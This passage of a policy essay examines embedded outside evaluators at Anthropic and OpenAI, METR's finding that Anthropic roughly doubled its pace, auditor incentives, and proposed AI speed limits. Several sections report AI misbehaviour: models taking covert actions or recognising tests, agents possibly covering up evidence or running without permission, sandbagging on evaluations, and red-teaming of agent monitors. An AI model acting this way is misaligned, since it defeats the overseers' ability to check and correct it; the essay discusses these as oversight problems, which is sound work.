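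Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision. It says a good evaluator needs enough expertise to notice when a test has gone wrong, access that includes information on how Anthropic trained a model, freedom to publish, and financial and operational independence, although Anthropic picks the evaluators itself.

### What OpenAI promised and what it has done

Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would give independent evaluators "employee-like access" as well. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations, which thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, describes in detail:

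| Reviewer | What it will examine | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice | Six people for four months; restricted use of conversations with staff |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run, and a narrower scope than METR proposed |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no publication of results on internal-only models |
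| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

Reinforcement learning is a stage of training in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It now accounts for much of what the strongest models can do, so METR will at least be examining an important training run.

The reviewers will see some of what OpenAI's own researchers use, including source code, training data and model checkpoints (copies of a model saved partway through training). This could be very good access for the questions they have taken on. But the programme so far offers very little for verifying a slowdown, because none of the reviewers will measure how fast OpenAI is developing its models or check whether it keeps its own safety commitments. METR had also asked to analyse internal incidents, and gave Hugging Face as its example.

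Reviewers also have less access than an employee would. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). If an employee whom OpenAI hasn't approved in advance approaches Apollo, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything substantive. This defeats much of the purpose of working inside the company, since an employee with something awkward to report may not be on the approved list.

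Apollo also can't publish what it learns in conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable.

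OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects these relationships to deepen, and that reviewers can ask to speak to people who aren't on the list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on frontier assurance, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. A second Transluce assessment, with broader access, should follow in early 2027. OpenAI has agreed in principle to a further METR assessment of its monitoring, but the two haven't settled the scope.

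Critics are less patient because Altman's original pledge went further than the White House accord on AI, which OpenAI says the programme fulfils. The accord, which Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI also signed, calls for independent evaluation but doesn't specify how to do it. Mikita Balesni, one of three safety researchers whom OpenAI recently dismissed, recalls seeing outside auditors negotiate for small improvements in access and asking colleagues why anyone was negotiating at all. The researchers' dismissal, ostensibly over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration, gives them a stake in the dispute, but they also know how these collaborations work because they worked closely on METR's Hugging Face investigation.

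OpenAI has since released data on the perplexity of its models over time. Perplexity is one of the candidate measures of pace, so outsiders can learn something from this data that they won't learn from the four assessments, although OpenAI produced the figures itself.

### METR's measurement of Anthropic's pace

METR's report on Anthropic appeared on 5 November, three weeks after the embedded arrangement, but was a separate project. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that work on the report had begun well before the arrangement, in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Unlike the embedded arrangement, the report's terms let Anthropic redact anything it liked.

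METR worked on the study from 12 August to 29 October. It wanted to know whether Anthropic's capabilities were growing faster than before, how much of any acceleration came from AI, and whether anything was likely to stop it. It had benchmark scores for unreleased models and samples of the benchmark tasks to measure growth. It had historical data on training compute, algorithmic efficiency and staff numbers to look for causes. It also saw staff surveys, counts of code written, figures for spending on AI agents, and internal documents about research that AI had done on its own.

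METR also held about 15 interviews with key staff, on topics agreed beforehand, excluding the most sensitive matters. Two Anthropic researchers who specialise in measuring the acceleration met with METR often and gave it a lot of their time. In a few cases, Anthropic withheld relevant information that it considered too sensitive to share.

The central measurement uses Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. METR estimated that Anthropic's models have climbed this index 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At the earlier rate, the progress Anthropic made in the year to October 2026 would have taken about two years.

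METR's overall judgement is a little less precise than this calculation. It thinks Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate of March 2024 to October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR guesses AI accounts for roughly 80% of the present acceleration and calls that figure very uncertain. Other causes probably played a large part in late 2025.

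Anthropic's employees gave much higher estimates in informal polls. Users of the company's strongest internal model said on average that it made them around 12 times as productive, twice what they had said about Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR gave these answers very little weight because people had put little effort into them and because one person's gain doesn't translate into the same gain for the company. For example, a researcher who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait for an experiment to finish.

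METR lists reasons to doubt its own headline figure. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, where AI may improve faster than at messier work. Progress in the earlier period may also have been unusually slow, which would make the later period look faster by comparison. The METR team had not expected to find substantial acceleration, according to thezvi, which counts in the study's favour.

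METR also looked for bottlenecks that could hold back progress over the next 12 months, such as a shortage of data or of compute for experiments, and saw no evidence of significant ones. But it is not confident in this conclusion, because its view changed several times as new information came in. It also reports that AI can't yet, on its own, make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training, though researchers at Anthropic described signs that this may change soon.

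### Twice as fast, and AI's share of it

According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic said in its August risk report that AI had made its research significantly faster, but that it did not yet believe the work was moving twice as fast as it would without AI. This finding and METR's can both be true because they rest on different comparisons. METR compared Anthropic's pace in October with its pace in an earlier period, whatever the cause of the change. Anthropic compared its pace in August with what it would have been without AI.

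Both can be true on METR's central figures. At 1.9 times the old pace, the additional progress is 0.9 of the old rate. If AI accounts for 80% of that, or 0.72, Anthropic would be moving at 1.18 times the old pace without it. AI would then be making the company about 1.6 times as fast (1.9/1.18), which is less than double. At the top of the confidence interval, the same calculation gives just over 2. Older models had already given researchers some help, so the speedup compared with no AI at all would be somewhat higher.

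The distinction matters because Anthropic's safety rules, its Responsible Scaling Policy, include a threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Ajeya Cotra of METR read her colleagues' report alongside the policy and thinks Anthropic has already crossed that threshold. METR published a review of the August risk report on the same day as its larger study. METR had seen both the public and private versions of the risk report, and concluded that the public one "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring".

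McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up the research. He promised a further report on where Anthropic stands in relation to its policy. An outside reviewer is useful in disputes like this. Anthropic's published statement about its speed was defensible, but METR could see from the private evidence that it would give the public too mild an impression.

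### Six people in a large company

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs objected to Anthropic's arrangement in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, saying, "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab." He argued that a team with an employee's access also receives an employee's volume of documents, and would spend most of its time keeping up with them while trying to design its own evaluations. He would still rather have the six reviewers than none. John Strand of Black Hills Information Security was much more enthusiastic and hoped other frontier companies would do the same.

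Krell is clearly right if the aim is to certify that nothing is wrong anywhere in the company, but verifying a slowdown may require less. A large training run occupies a great many chips and people for weeks, so six well-placed reviewers have a decent chance of noticing one. Detection doesn't have to be certain to deter cheating. In Li Gan's illustrative example, a 32% chance was enough. Small experiments that make research more efficient would be much harder to notice, and much of the recent acceleration seems to come from them.

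Speed is also a problem. METR's study took 11 weeks, more than half the time a follower with as much compute as the leader needs to catch up in Gan's model. Checking a clear limit should be faster than estimating a growth rate from scratch, but nobody has tried it.

A rival company may also learn little from these reviews. METR now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, but it has measured only Anthropic's pace, and OpenAI has limited it to examining misbehaviour in a single training run. Anthropic therefore can't use METR's work to find out whether OpenAI is slowing down.

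### Evidence that the public cannot check

METR submitted about 100 pages to Anthropic. For the public version, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, including the detailed description of the data and the analysis of bottlenecks. METR could disclose how much access it had, that Anthropic had made redactions, and which findings depended on the redacted material. It acknowledged that the public has to rely on METR's judgement more than is ideal.

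McCandlish accepted that the redactions make the work harder to check, but defended them. He wrote that the details are commercially sensitive and that publishing them "risks handing out a roadmap for others to go faster", which would worsen the danger METR was studying. That argument is reasonable during a race, and the model by Emery-Xu and colleagues gives it some support when rivals are close. But Anthropic also has ordinary commercial reasons to hide the same details, and an outsider can't separate the two motives.

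Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks. METR disclosed in August that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models and later probed its systems, though it believes they reached nothing sensitive.

Despite the redactions, anyone who trusts METR now has good reason to believe that Anthropic sped up. Rival companies and foreign governments that don't trust METR have learned much less, and they are the ones that need assurance. A second reviewer, bound by the same confidentiality, could check the full report without revealing anything to competitors. thezvi favours the more forceful remedy of having Congress subpoena it.

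A company can also influence a report without removing its conclusions. OpenAI changed the structure, tone and emphasis of an outside report on the Hugging Face incident and removed non-public data, according to RBC-Ukraine's *Контроль замість безпеки*, which cites Reuters. The researchers involved said their main conclusions remained. Over 200 scientists and researchers have since signed an open letter calling for fully independent reviews, broad access to models and protection for reviewers against retaliation.

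### Models that behave differently when tested

Even a reviewer with generous access depends on tests that a model may recognise as tests. In 2025 OpenAI and Apollo trained a model called o3 not to take covert actions, such as withholding relevant information from its user, and the rate of such actions in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) cautioned that the results might be misleading, because models were getting better at recognising when someone was evaluating them. Some of the improvement may have occurred because o3 recognised that it was being tested.

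Embedded reviewers can partly avoid this problem by studying what models do in ordinary internal work rather than in staged tests. Apollo will examine whether OpenAI's models have tried to undermine their developers during internal use. Reviewers need trustworthy records of that work, though, and METR warned in October that AI systems could start covering up evidence of their own misbehaviour. One METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its internal agents, and later another METR employee and a researcher from Redwood Research did the same at OpenAI. Both exercises uncovered new vulnerabilities, which the companies could then fix.

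A model that cheats or holds back on tests is more of a problem for judging safety than for judging pace, since a company's schedules and chip use don't depend on how its models behave. But it would also distort the test scores that make up the index behind METR's estimate.

### What happens after a finding

Anthropic's terms let METR inspect, ask questions and publish, but don't give it a say in whether Anthropic starts a training run or releases a model. thezvi supports outside testing and auditing, but worries that neither has any enforcement power, and thinks the promise of employee-like access has not been fully kept because the companies have valuable intellectual property to protect.

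Publicity and persuasion can still have some effect. In May METR reviewed the section on automated AI research in Anthropic's February risk report. METR (2026) expected the company to revise the public version along the lines anticipated in METR's updated review. The November study found something much more serious than a flaw in a report, but no one was required to act on it. The delay to pretraining that Anthropic announced at the end of the month was voluntary.

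A mutual slowdown may not require reviewers to have a veto, since in Gan's model the rival's response deters breaches. For companies, a regulator might impose a penalty instead. Either way, someone who can respond has to learn of a breach quickly and believe the report. The announced terms provide for publication but don't name anyone METR must alert. Amodei wants federal legislation to include embedded evaluators, which could give their findings legal consequences. For now, publicity is the only penalty evaluators can impose, and the company under review chooses the evaluators.

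## What makes an outside reviewer report the truth

A company that chooses its own reviewer can choose a lenient one, and the reviewer knows this. Even an honest reviewer who hopes to be hired again has a reason to give the company the benefit of the doubt on close calls and to word bad findings gently. In most industries this incentive comes from the fee, but in AI it can also come from access, because a reviewer who loses access can't do the job at all.

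Credit ratings offer some evidence of the effect. Two finance researchers, Strobl and Xia, compared the ratings that two agencies gave to the same companies, one agency paid by the companies and the other by investors. The ratings differed more where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. This comparison leaves room for other explanations, much more than a randomised experiment on factory pollution in India does.

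### Pollution audits in Gujarat

*Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) studied environmental audits in the state of Gujarat, where a court introduced them in 1996. Each plant with a high potential to pollute had to choose and pay a certified auditor. The auditor visited three times a year, measured pollutants in the plant's wastewater and chimney gases, and sent a report to the plant and the state regulator.

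The scheme required audit teams to get a new certificate every two years, barred firms from auditing the same plant for more than three years running, and allowed auditors to be decertified for filing inaccurate reports. The reports were still so unreliable that the regulator barely used them. Plants said they paid about 24,000 rupees for an audit on average, while a proper one cost roughly 40,000 at a textile plant, the most common kind in the study, so many auditors were evidently not taking all the measurements.

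To check the auditors' reports, the researchers had independent engineering colleges measure the same pollutants at the same places. Auditors had reported that 93% of plants were within the legal limit for particulates from boiler chimneys, but the colleges found 59% of readings above it. Across all pollutants, about 29% of audit readings falsely showed compliance, and a suspicious number of them were just under the limit.

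The trial covered all 473 eligible plants in the regions of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers left 240 under the old rules and put 233, chosen at random, under new ones with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- Auditors received a flat 45,000 rupees per plant from a common pool, enough to cover the measurements and leave a modest profit.
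- Engineering colleges remeasured a random 20% of the readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

| | Old rules | New rules |
|---|---|---|
| Audit readings that falsely showed compliance, all pollutants | 29% | 5% |
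| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to auditors | 73% | 39% |
| Particulate readings just under the limit, according to the colleges | 19% | 14% |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though the particulate figures show that auditors still misreported some readings. Some audit firms worked under both sets of rules at the same time, 9 in the first year and 15 in the second. Comparing each firm's reports under the two sets of rules gave the same result, so better auditors choosing to join the new scheme can't explain the drop.

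Plants under the new rules also polluted less. A separate survey about six months after the last audits found that their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower, with the biggest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Those plants had the most to lose from an honest report, because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for large violations. In the year before the trial, it had cut off utilities at about one plant in ten.

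The four changes were made together, so the experiment can't show which mattered most. Duflo and colleagues argue that each needs the others. Higher pay without remeasurement invites bribes, and remeasurement does little if plants still choose the auditor, because a reputation for leniency still brings in work. That may also be why the three-year limit achieved so little, since an auditor about to lose one client had reason to look lenient to the next.

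Duflo and colleagues caution that the results may not apply to other sectors, and AI is very different from textile manufacturing. Gujarat had hundreds of plants, dozens of audit firms and a legal limit for each pollutant, while frontier AI has a handful of companies, few qualified reviewers and, so far, no agreed limits.

### Bank examiners and Silicon Valley Bank

Amodei and Anthropic compare embedded evaluators to bank supervisors. A large bank knows its own risks better than any outsider, so regulators station examiners inside to notice dangerous risk-taking early. Anthropic admits the parallel is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

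The biggest difference between a resident examiner at a large American bank and an embedded evaluator at an AI company is legal power. Both work on site and see internal documents, but only the examiner has the backing of a public authority. The examiner follows the bank's risks and controls throughout the year, and the bank is legally required to open its books and can't remove the examiner over an unwelcome finding. If the bank doesn't fix a serious problem, the authority can order it to change its practices, fine it or remove its executives. Examiners therefore don't depend on publicity to get problems fixed, and they keep most of what they find confidential.

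Even with such powers, supervisors failed at Silicon Valley Bank, which collapsed in March 2023. The Federal Reserve (2023), the bank's main federal supervisor, reviewed its own conduct afterwards. It blamed the bank's directors and managers for failing to manage their risks, but it also found that supervisors hadn't fully appreciated how vulnerable the bank was becoming as it grew larger and more complex. It also found that when supervisors did identify weaknesses, they didn't do enough to make sure the bank fixed them. Michael Barr, the Fed official who led the review, said supervisors "failed to take forceful enough action", as reported by Zahn (2023) in *Federal Reserve says it 'failed' in run up to Silicon Valley Bank*.

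In his cover letter, quoted in bankregblog's *The Fed's Report on the Failure of Silicon Valley Bank*, Barr put part of the blame on policy, saying that a change in the stance of supervision had reduced standards. KQED describes the change as a 2019 decision to exempt all but the biggest banks from strict scrutiny, together with a cultural shift towards less assertive policing. This explanation calls for some caution, because Barr had replaced the official who oversaw the 2019 changes. The Fed's admission that it failed to act is more credible, because it had no obvious reason to exaggerate that failure.

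Li Gan's model assumes that a rival that finds a breach during a slowdown will respond to it, and the bank's failure shows that this is optimistic. If whoever receives the findings acts on only half of them, reviewers would have to find about 64% of breaches, instead of the 32% in his example, to deter breaches equally well. Training the people who receive reports to act on them may then help as much as hiring better reviewers.

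The other fault, supervisors falling behind a fast-growing bank, is also a concern for AI reviews. The faster a company's models improve, the sooner a reviewer's knowledge of the company goes out of date.

### Who pays the reviewers

METR doesn't need any company's business to survive. Most of its money comes from donations by foundations and individuals, and a small amount comes from advising the European Union's AI Office. It has accepted no funding from AI companies, and it can't take donations from employees of frontier companies or at their direction. METR's *Featured Research* says that METR accepts no payment for its risk assessments. In August it announced commitments of about $71 million from the previous six months.

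The companies do give METR access to their models and a large amount of free use, which it relies on for its own research as well as for evaluations. Donors who support its mission of helping the world avoid catastrophic mistakes with AI may also be more receptive to findings of danger than to findings of its absence. A sceptic could therefore suspect METR of alarmism as easily as of leniency. Having someone with different funders repeat the measurements would be a sensible check on both.

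METR has visibly made concessions for access. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which looked at whether AI agents working inside the companies could start running without permission. METR concluded that they could plausibly do so on a small scale, but couldn't make this very hard to stop. It acknowledged that its need for good working relationships had shaped the process. Companies could leave silently, and METR set a high bar for contesting redactions and left out some unflattering claims.

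It would be unfair to equate this with Gujarat, where auditors invented readings. METR also said that the companies had given it more access and editorial independence than in earlier outside evaluations, and it might have got neither if it had insisted on tougher terms. Still, METR made allowances for the companies even though it takes no money from them, and it needed them to take part again in the repeat exercise it hoped to run in late 2026.

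### Who chooses the reviewers and who can drop them

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) defines independence to include owning no shares in the company under review. The definition doesn't cover who appoints the reviewer. Anthropic and OpenAI each appoint their own reviewers, and CNA reports that experts have raised this as a concern.

Because the arrangements are voluntary, a company can also decline to renew them. When Apollo Research's four months at OpenAI end, OpenAI could respond to a harsh report by choosing a different reviewer for the next round, and outsiders would struggle to tell this from an ordinary change of priorities. A fixed term that the company can't cut short would help, as would a duty to explain publicly why a reviewer left. Neither would protect a reviewer as well as the Gujarat rule that a plant had to use the auditor assigned to it.

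There is a decent case for letting companies choose their reviewers, at least for now. A company that voluntarily invites reviewers in mostly wants credibility, and a reviewer known for being soft can provide little of it. thezvi thinks the four organisations OpenAI picked are good choices. METR has also published findings that must have been at least partly unwelcome, such as those in its November review of Anthropic's risk report.

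This protection could weaken if governments made reviews compulsory but let companies choose their reviewers. Before the experiment in Gujarat, the plants, the auditors and the regulator all told the researchers that the audits were unreliable. Plants kept buying them because the law required a report, whether or not anyone believed it. A badly designed mandate could create a similar market for unreliable AI evaluations, so a law that requires reviews should probably also prevent companies from choosing their reviewers.

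### Rotation among very few people

Between October 2025 and November 2026, METR published at least eight reviews, tests or studies of Anthropic and its models. That experience helps METR know where to look, but it may also make METR more sympathetic to Anthropic. Duflo and colleagues cite psychological research suggesting that auditors can't stay impartial when deeply involved in a client's interests. But in their own study, the same audit firms reported much more honestly under better incentives.

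The usual remedy is to rotate reviewers, but there aren't many people to rotate. METR's website lists 25 technical staff, and six METR employees already work inside Anthropic. A replacement team would need months to learn how the company works, and a breach would be easier to hide during that time. There are also so few frontier companies that an evaluator who left one would soon seek access to another, much like the Gujarat auditors with their three-year limit.

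Secrecy makes it even harder for companies to share evaluators. Anthropic keeps some details of model architecture from its evaluators partly because they may also work for other companies. Clubic reports that the METR team at Anthropic is kept separate even from METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects. This protects Anthropic's secrets, but it prevents the colleagues best placed to question a lenient judgement from seeing the evidence behind it.

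Random assignment might still work with only four or five qualified organisations. The company would have a fair idea of who might come, but it couldn't punish any of them for an unfavourable report by withholding the next engagement. However, it would have to trust all of them with its secrets, and the negotiations of autumn 2026 suggest that it would be hard to persuade.

### Levels of assurance

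Readers of an audit also need to know how much the auditor accepted without checking. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels to show this. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions only about a particular system. At the higher levels, they take less for granted and examine the whole organisation.

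| Level | What it offers | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The best of existing practice | Proposed baseline for frontier AI generally |
| 2 | More non-public information, less reliance on the company's word, and a broader view of the company | Proposed near-term goal for the leading companies |
| 3 | Fewer assumptions than level 2 | Not yet feasible |
| 4 | Auditors can rule out significant deception by the company | Not yet feasible |

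Judging from the published terms, METR's position inside Anthropic looks like a step towards level 2, though no one has certified it. A rival that suspects a secret breakout would ideally want level 4, because only level 4 rules out the kind of deception it fears. Deterrence requires less assurance, so a level 2 audit might be enough, though it would be less useful against a company that had planned its deception around the auditors.

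To keep auditors independent, Brundage and colleagues also propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contracts so that companies can't shop around for a favourable auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between companies and auditors. The field is small enough for the waiting periods to have a practical effect. The paper's contributors include staff of METR, Apollo and Transluce, three of the four organisations that OpenAI later picked. Another contributor, Dean Ball, has since joined OpenAI.

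Disclosure and waiting periods are worthwhile, but they resemble the safeguards that Gujarat already had on paper. Two other proposals are closer to the changes that the experiment tested. The first is to find ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. The second is an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modeled on the nonprofit that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since a 2002 law. That nonprofit decides who may audit and imposes fines. An auditor of auditors could repeat a random sample of AI evaluations, as the engineering colleges did with pollution readings.

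Brundage and colleagues also want audit conclusions to lapse automatically when their assumptions no longer hold, since a finding can become misleading within days or weeks. In a slowdown, last month's finding of compliance would lapse once a company started using a new data centre or began another training run.

### Checking reviewers against the truth

In Gujarat, the researchers could tell an honest auditor from a lenient one because they had a second measurement for comparison. AI evaluators often have no equivalent. Cotra (2026), writing in a personal capacity in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, worries that people talk of "verifying" and "auditing" before the science can support it. She argues that there are no settled methods for measuring whether an AI system might try to undermine human control, and that companies don't make standardised safety claims that an auditor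 could clearly confirm or refute. Two competent, honest teams could study the same model and disagree about how dangerous it is. Nobody could pay them for accuracy, and a regulator couldn't easily show that either had been lenient.

A reviewer's report on pace is easier to check than one on safety. Two teams with the same records should agree on when a training run began and roughly how many chips it used, so a second team could catch a reviewer who had distorted the answer. The teams would find it harder to agree on whether the company's safeguards were good enough to let it speed up again. A slowdown agreement that ties its limits to dates and compute gives reviewers less room for leniency than one that ties them to a judgement of risk.

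## Shared safety standards and speed limits

METR could show that Anthropic had nearly doubled its pace, but it could not call this a breach because nobody had set a maximum. With an agreed limit, a reviewer can check whether a company has exceeded it, and rivals and regulators know whether to respond. Amodei conceded in June that the policies safety advocates had mostly pursued until then, such as transparency laws, chip export controls and data collection on jobs, were not enough.

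A common limit also lets companies slow down without losing ground to each other. Suppose one company is 90 days ahead of another, and a safety procedure adds 60 days to each new generation of models. If only the leader adopts it, its lead shrinks to 30 days after one generation, and after two it is 30 days behind. If both adopt it, the leader stays 90 days ahead, though both companies wait longer for the revenue from better models. In terms of the payoff table, if everyone keeps a common rule, no company ends up with S, the payoff from holding back alone.

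Rivals may all want a common rule but disagree about which one, because the same rule can burden some companies far more than others. For example, a cap on chips used for research barely affects a company that uses most of its chips to serve customers.

### Coordinated pausing

An early scheme of this kind came from two researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing* (2023). Earlier calls for a moratorium would have stopped frontier development across the board, whereas their scheme takes effect only when someone discovers a danger:

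1. Developers or outside testers check each frontier model for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to design biological weapons.
2. If a model fails, its developer stops training and deploying it and similar models, restricts access to similar models already in use, and holds back related research.
3. Other developers learn of the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
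4. The developer guards the model against theft, investigates why it failed and tries to make it safer.
5. Developers resume once they have reached certain safety thresholds.

The third step reduces the competitive disadvantage of honest testing. A developer that reports a failure has to stop, but its closest rivals have to stop too, so it falls behind less than it would by stopping alone.

Alaga and Schuett describe four versions, which differ in what keeps a developer from refusing to pause. In the first, pausing is voluntary, and a developer that refuses faces only public pressure. In the second, developers agree in advance to pause under certain conditions, so each at least knows what the others have promised.

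In the third version, a single auditor tests the models of several developers, all of whom agree to pause if any model fails. This gives much more assurance, because a company doesn't have to rely on a rival's own announcement. The auditor's contracts would have to let it notify the other developers, a right that METR's announced terms at Anthropic don't mention. In the fourth version, the law requires developers to run the tests and to pause, probably with fines for those that don't. Only this version covers developers that wouldn't sign an agreement.

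All four leave open how dangerous a capability has to be to trigger a pause, and which models count as similar. Alaga and Schuett cite a survey of 51 experts in which 93% thought developers should pause if they find "sufficiently dangerous capabilities". The experts might have agreed less if the question had defined "sufficiently".

### What a rule could limit

Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, sorts the proposals into limits on the resources that go into AI development, safety standards that companies must meet before continuing, and limits on how much progress they may make at a time. He would combine all three in sequence. He also warns that if no workable version is ready, politicians will choose a crude one, such as shutting down one or two companies.

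The most familiar rule sets a threshold for dangerous capabilities. Testers measure what a model can do in fields such as biology and hacking, and the developer may not release a model above the threshold without adequate safeguards. A developer can avoid this rule by keeping the model in-house, where it can still help build its successor. A developer could also train a model to underperform on the tests. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* suggests that auditors could detect this by giving the model extra training on the tested tasks, and by having AI systems search the company's research for signs of it.

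A release rule most burdens whoever has the strongest model and companies that publish their models for anyone to download, since those companies can't withdraw a model if a problem is found later. The United States would probably keep its lead under such a rule. ChinaTalk argues that if Chinese companies gain six months of progress by closely following American ones, and American companies hold their models back for an extra six months, Chinese companies lose about six months of new models to learn from.

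A ceiling on estimated risk comes closer to what people worry about. In the AI Futures Project's version, several outside assessors would each estimate the chance that a company's work over a coming period leads to an irreversible AI takeover. The regulator would average the estimates and require every company to stay below, say, 1% a month. Three companies at that ceiling for 18 months would carry a combined risk of 1 − 0.99^54, or about 42%, if their risks are independent. The group admits this is enormously high. It chose the 1% ceiling to match an example in which full-speed development carries a 75% risk and regulation could cut this to around 40% while keeping the United States ahead of China.

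To evade a risk ceiling, a company has to persuade the assessors that its AI is safer than it is, and their mistake would be hard to prove. The ceiling's main attraction is that it constrains companies with weak safeguards most, so a company could be allowed to go faster if it chose a safer design. But a government could use the assessors' judgement calls to punish a company it dislikes. A domestic risk ceiling can also backfire while a foreign rival races, as Gan found.

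Compute is easier to measure than risk. The AI Futures Project suggests that frontier companies devote at least 70% of their compute to serving customers and at least 25% to safety research, leaving at most 5% for making models more capable. To stop companies from passing off capability research as safety research, it would require them to publish the code and results of anything they count as safety research, with limited exceptions. Rivals would then also benefit from any capability gains in the published work.

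Dean and Larsen (2026) work out the accounting for such a rule in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. A company would log every job on its chips, including who ran it, for how long and with which data. It would convert different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by purpose and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks. An outside auditor would check them. In their example, a company cuts capability research from 64% of its compute to 19% and raises the share that serves customers from 19% to 51%.

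A company trying to cheat would look for compute outside the log, for instance by paying another company to generate training data. It could also label capability research as something else, which is tempting because many projects improve both safety and capability. Dean and Larsen concede that their basic method isn't robust enough to verify a slowdown, but argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6% even when a company is trying hard to cheat.

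Requiring companies to reserve a minimum share of compute for customers most restricts those with a strong research programme and few customers. Mark Zuckerberg has suggested that Meta might shift compute from research to serving users, and Leicht remarks that Meta is better at deploying mediocre products than at making breakthroughs anyway. A percentage cap on research also favours whoever owns the most chips, and it allows more research as companies buy more. If compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, a company that cut its research share from 64% to 15% would return to its original amount of research compute in a little over a year.

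Another approach restricts automated AI research directly. The AI Futures Project proposes that companies may use a model for AI research only after a delay, perhaps nine months from the end of its training. Auditors would review what newer models were doing and judge whether it counted as AI research. A company could disguise the work as ordinary programming or run it on unmonitored chips. Lifland (2026) therefore argues in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that even a rule about a model's age needs a verified account of the company's compute.

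An age rule is most restrictive for the company that has automated the most research and depends on its newest model to do it. People who doubt that recursive self-improvement will speed up progress much give up little by accepting the rule, because if they are right it will hardly slow anyone. That may make it easier to agree on than a cap on compute, which restricts sceptics as much as everyone else.

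The most direct speed limit would set a minimum time between models or a maximum gain in capability per year. A minimum interval is easy to check, but companies could respond by making bigger jumps between models, or claim that a model they update continuously is still the same model. A maximum gain requires measuring capability, and a company could hold improvements back until after the measurement. Either rule would roughly preserve the companies' order, so those behind the leader would lose the most. Under a fixed ceiling on capability, the leader would lose the most, because it would have to stop at the ceiling while the others caught up.

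### Whether anyone can measure the frontier

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, prefers pacing to a pause, but he argued on a ChinaTalk podcast in September that nobody can measure the frontier. If a rule had capped Anthropic's progress at twice its earlier rate, METR couldn't have told whether the company broke it, because the limit would have fallen well inside METR's margin of error.

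On 22 November, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI developers adopt common limits based on perplexity and other measurements, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI chief scientist urges industry limits on AI development*. Developers would commit not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. Altman endorsed the idea, but Pachocki didn't specify the first limit or when it might take effect.

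Perplexity depends on how much probability a model gives to the piece of text that comes next. A model that always gave the right piece a 25% chance would have a perplexity of 4, and a perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1. Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits* reports OpenAI's figures as roughly 0.99 for GPT-3.5, 0.91 for GPT-4 and below 0.8 for the latest models. Ordinary perplexity can't fall below 1, so these figures must be on some other scale. Companies would have to agree on such details before they could compare scores.

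Pachocki argues that perplexity has stayed meaningful while models outgrew one benchmark after another. But a developer can also make a model more capable without changing its perplexity, by improving how it reasons. A limit on perplexity alone would push companies towards improving reasoning instead.

Another way to answer Lambert's objection is to set limits that don't depend on measuring capability. Auditors can check how old a model is, or how many chips a company uses for research, without knowing how capable the model is. They still have to decide what counts as research, and companies can still discover better methods within the limits. Lambert's objection is therefore serious for a cap on progress but much weaker for rules based on model age or compute.

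### The Institute for Progress proposal

A rule that stops some research also has to cover the staff and chips it frees. In their work on recursive self-improvement, Fist and Khan propose setting thresholds for the most dangerous research activities and moving staff and compute to safer work.

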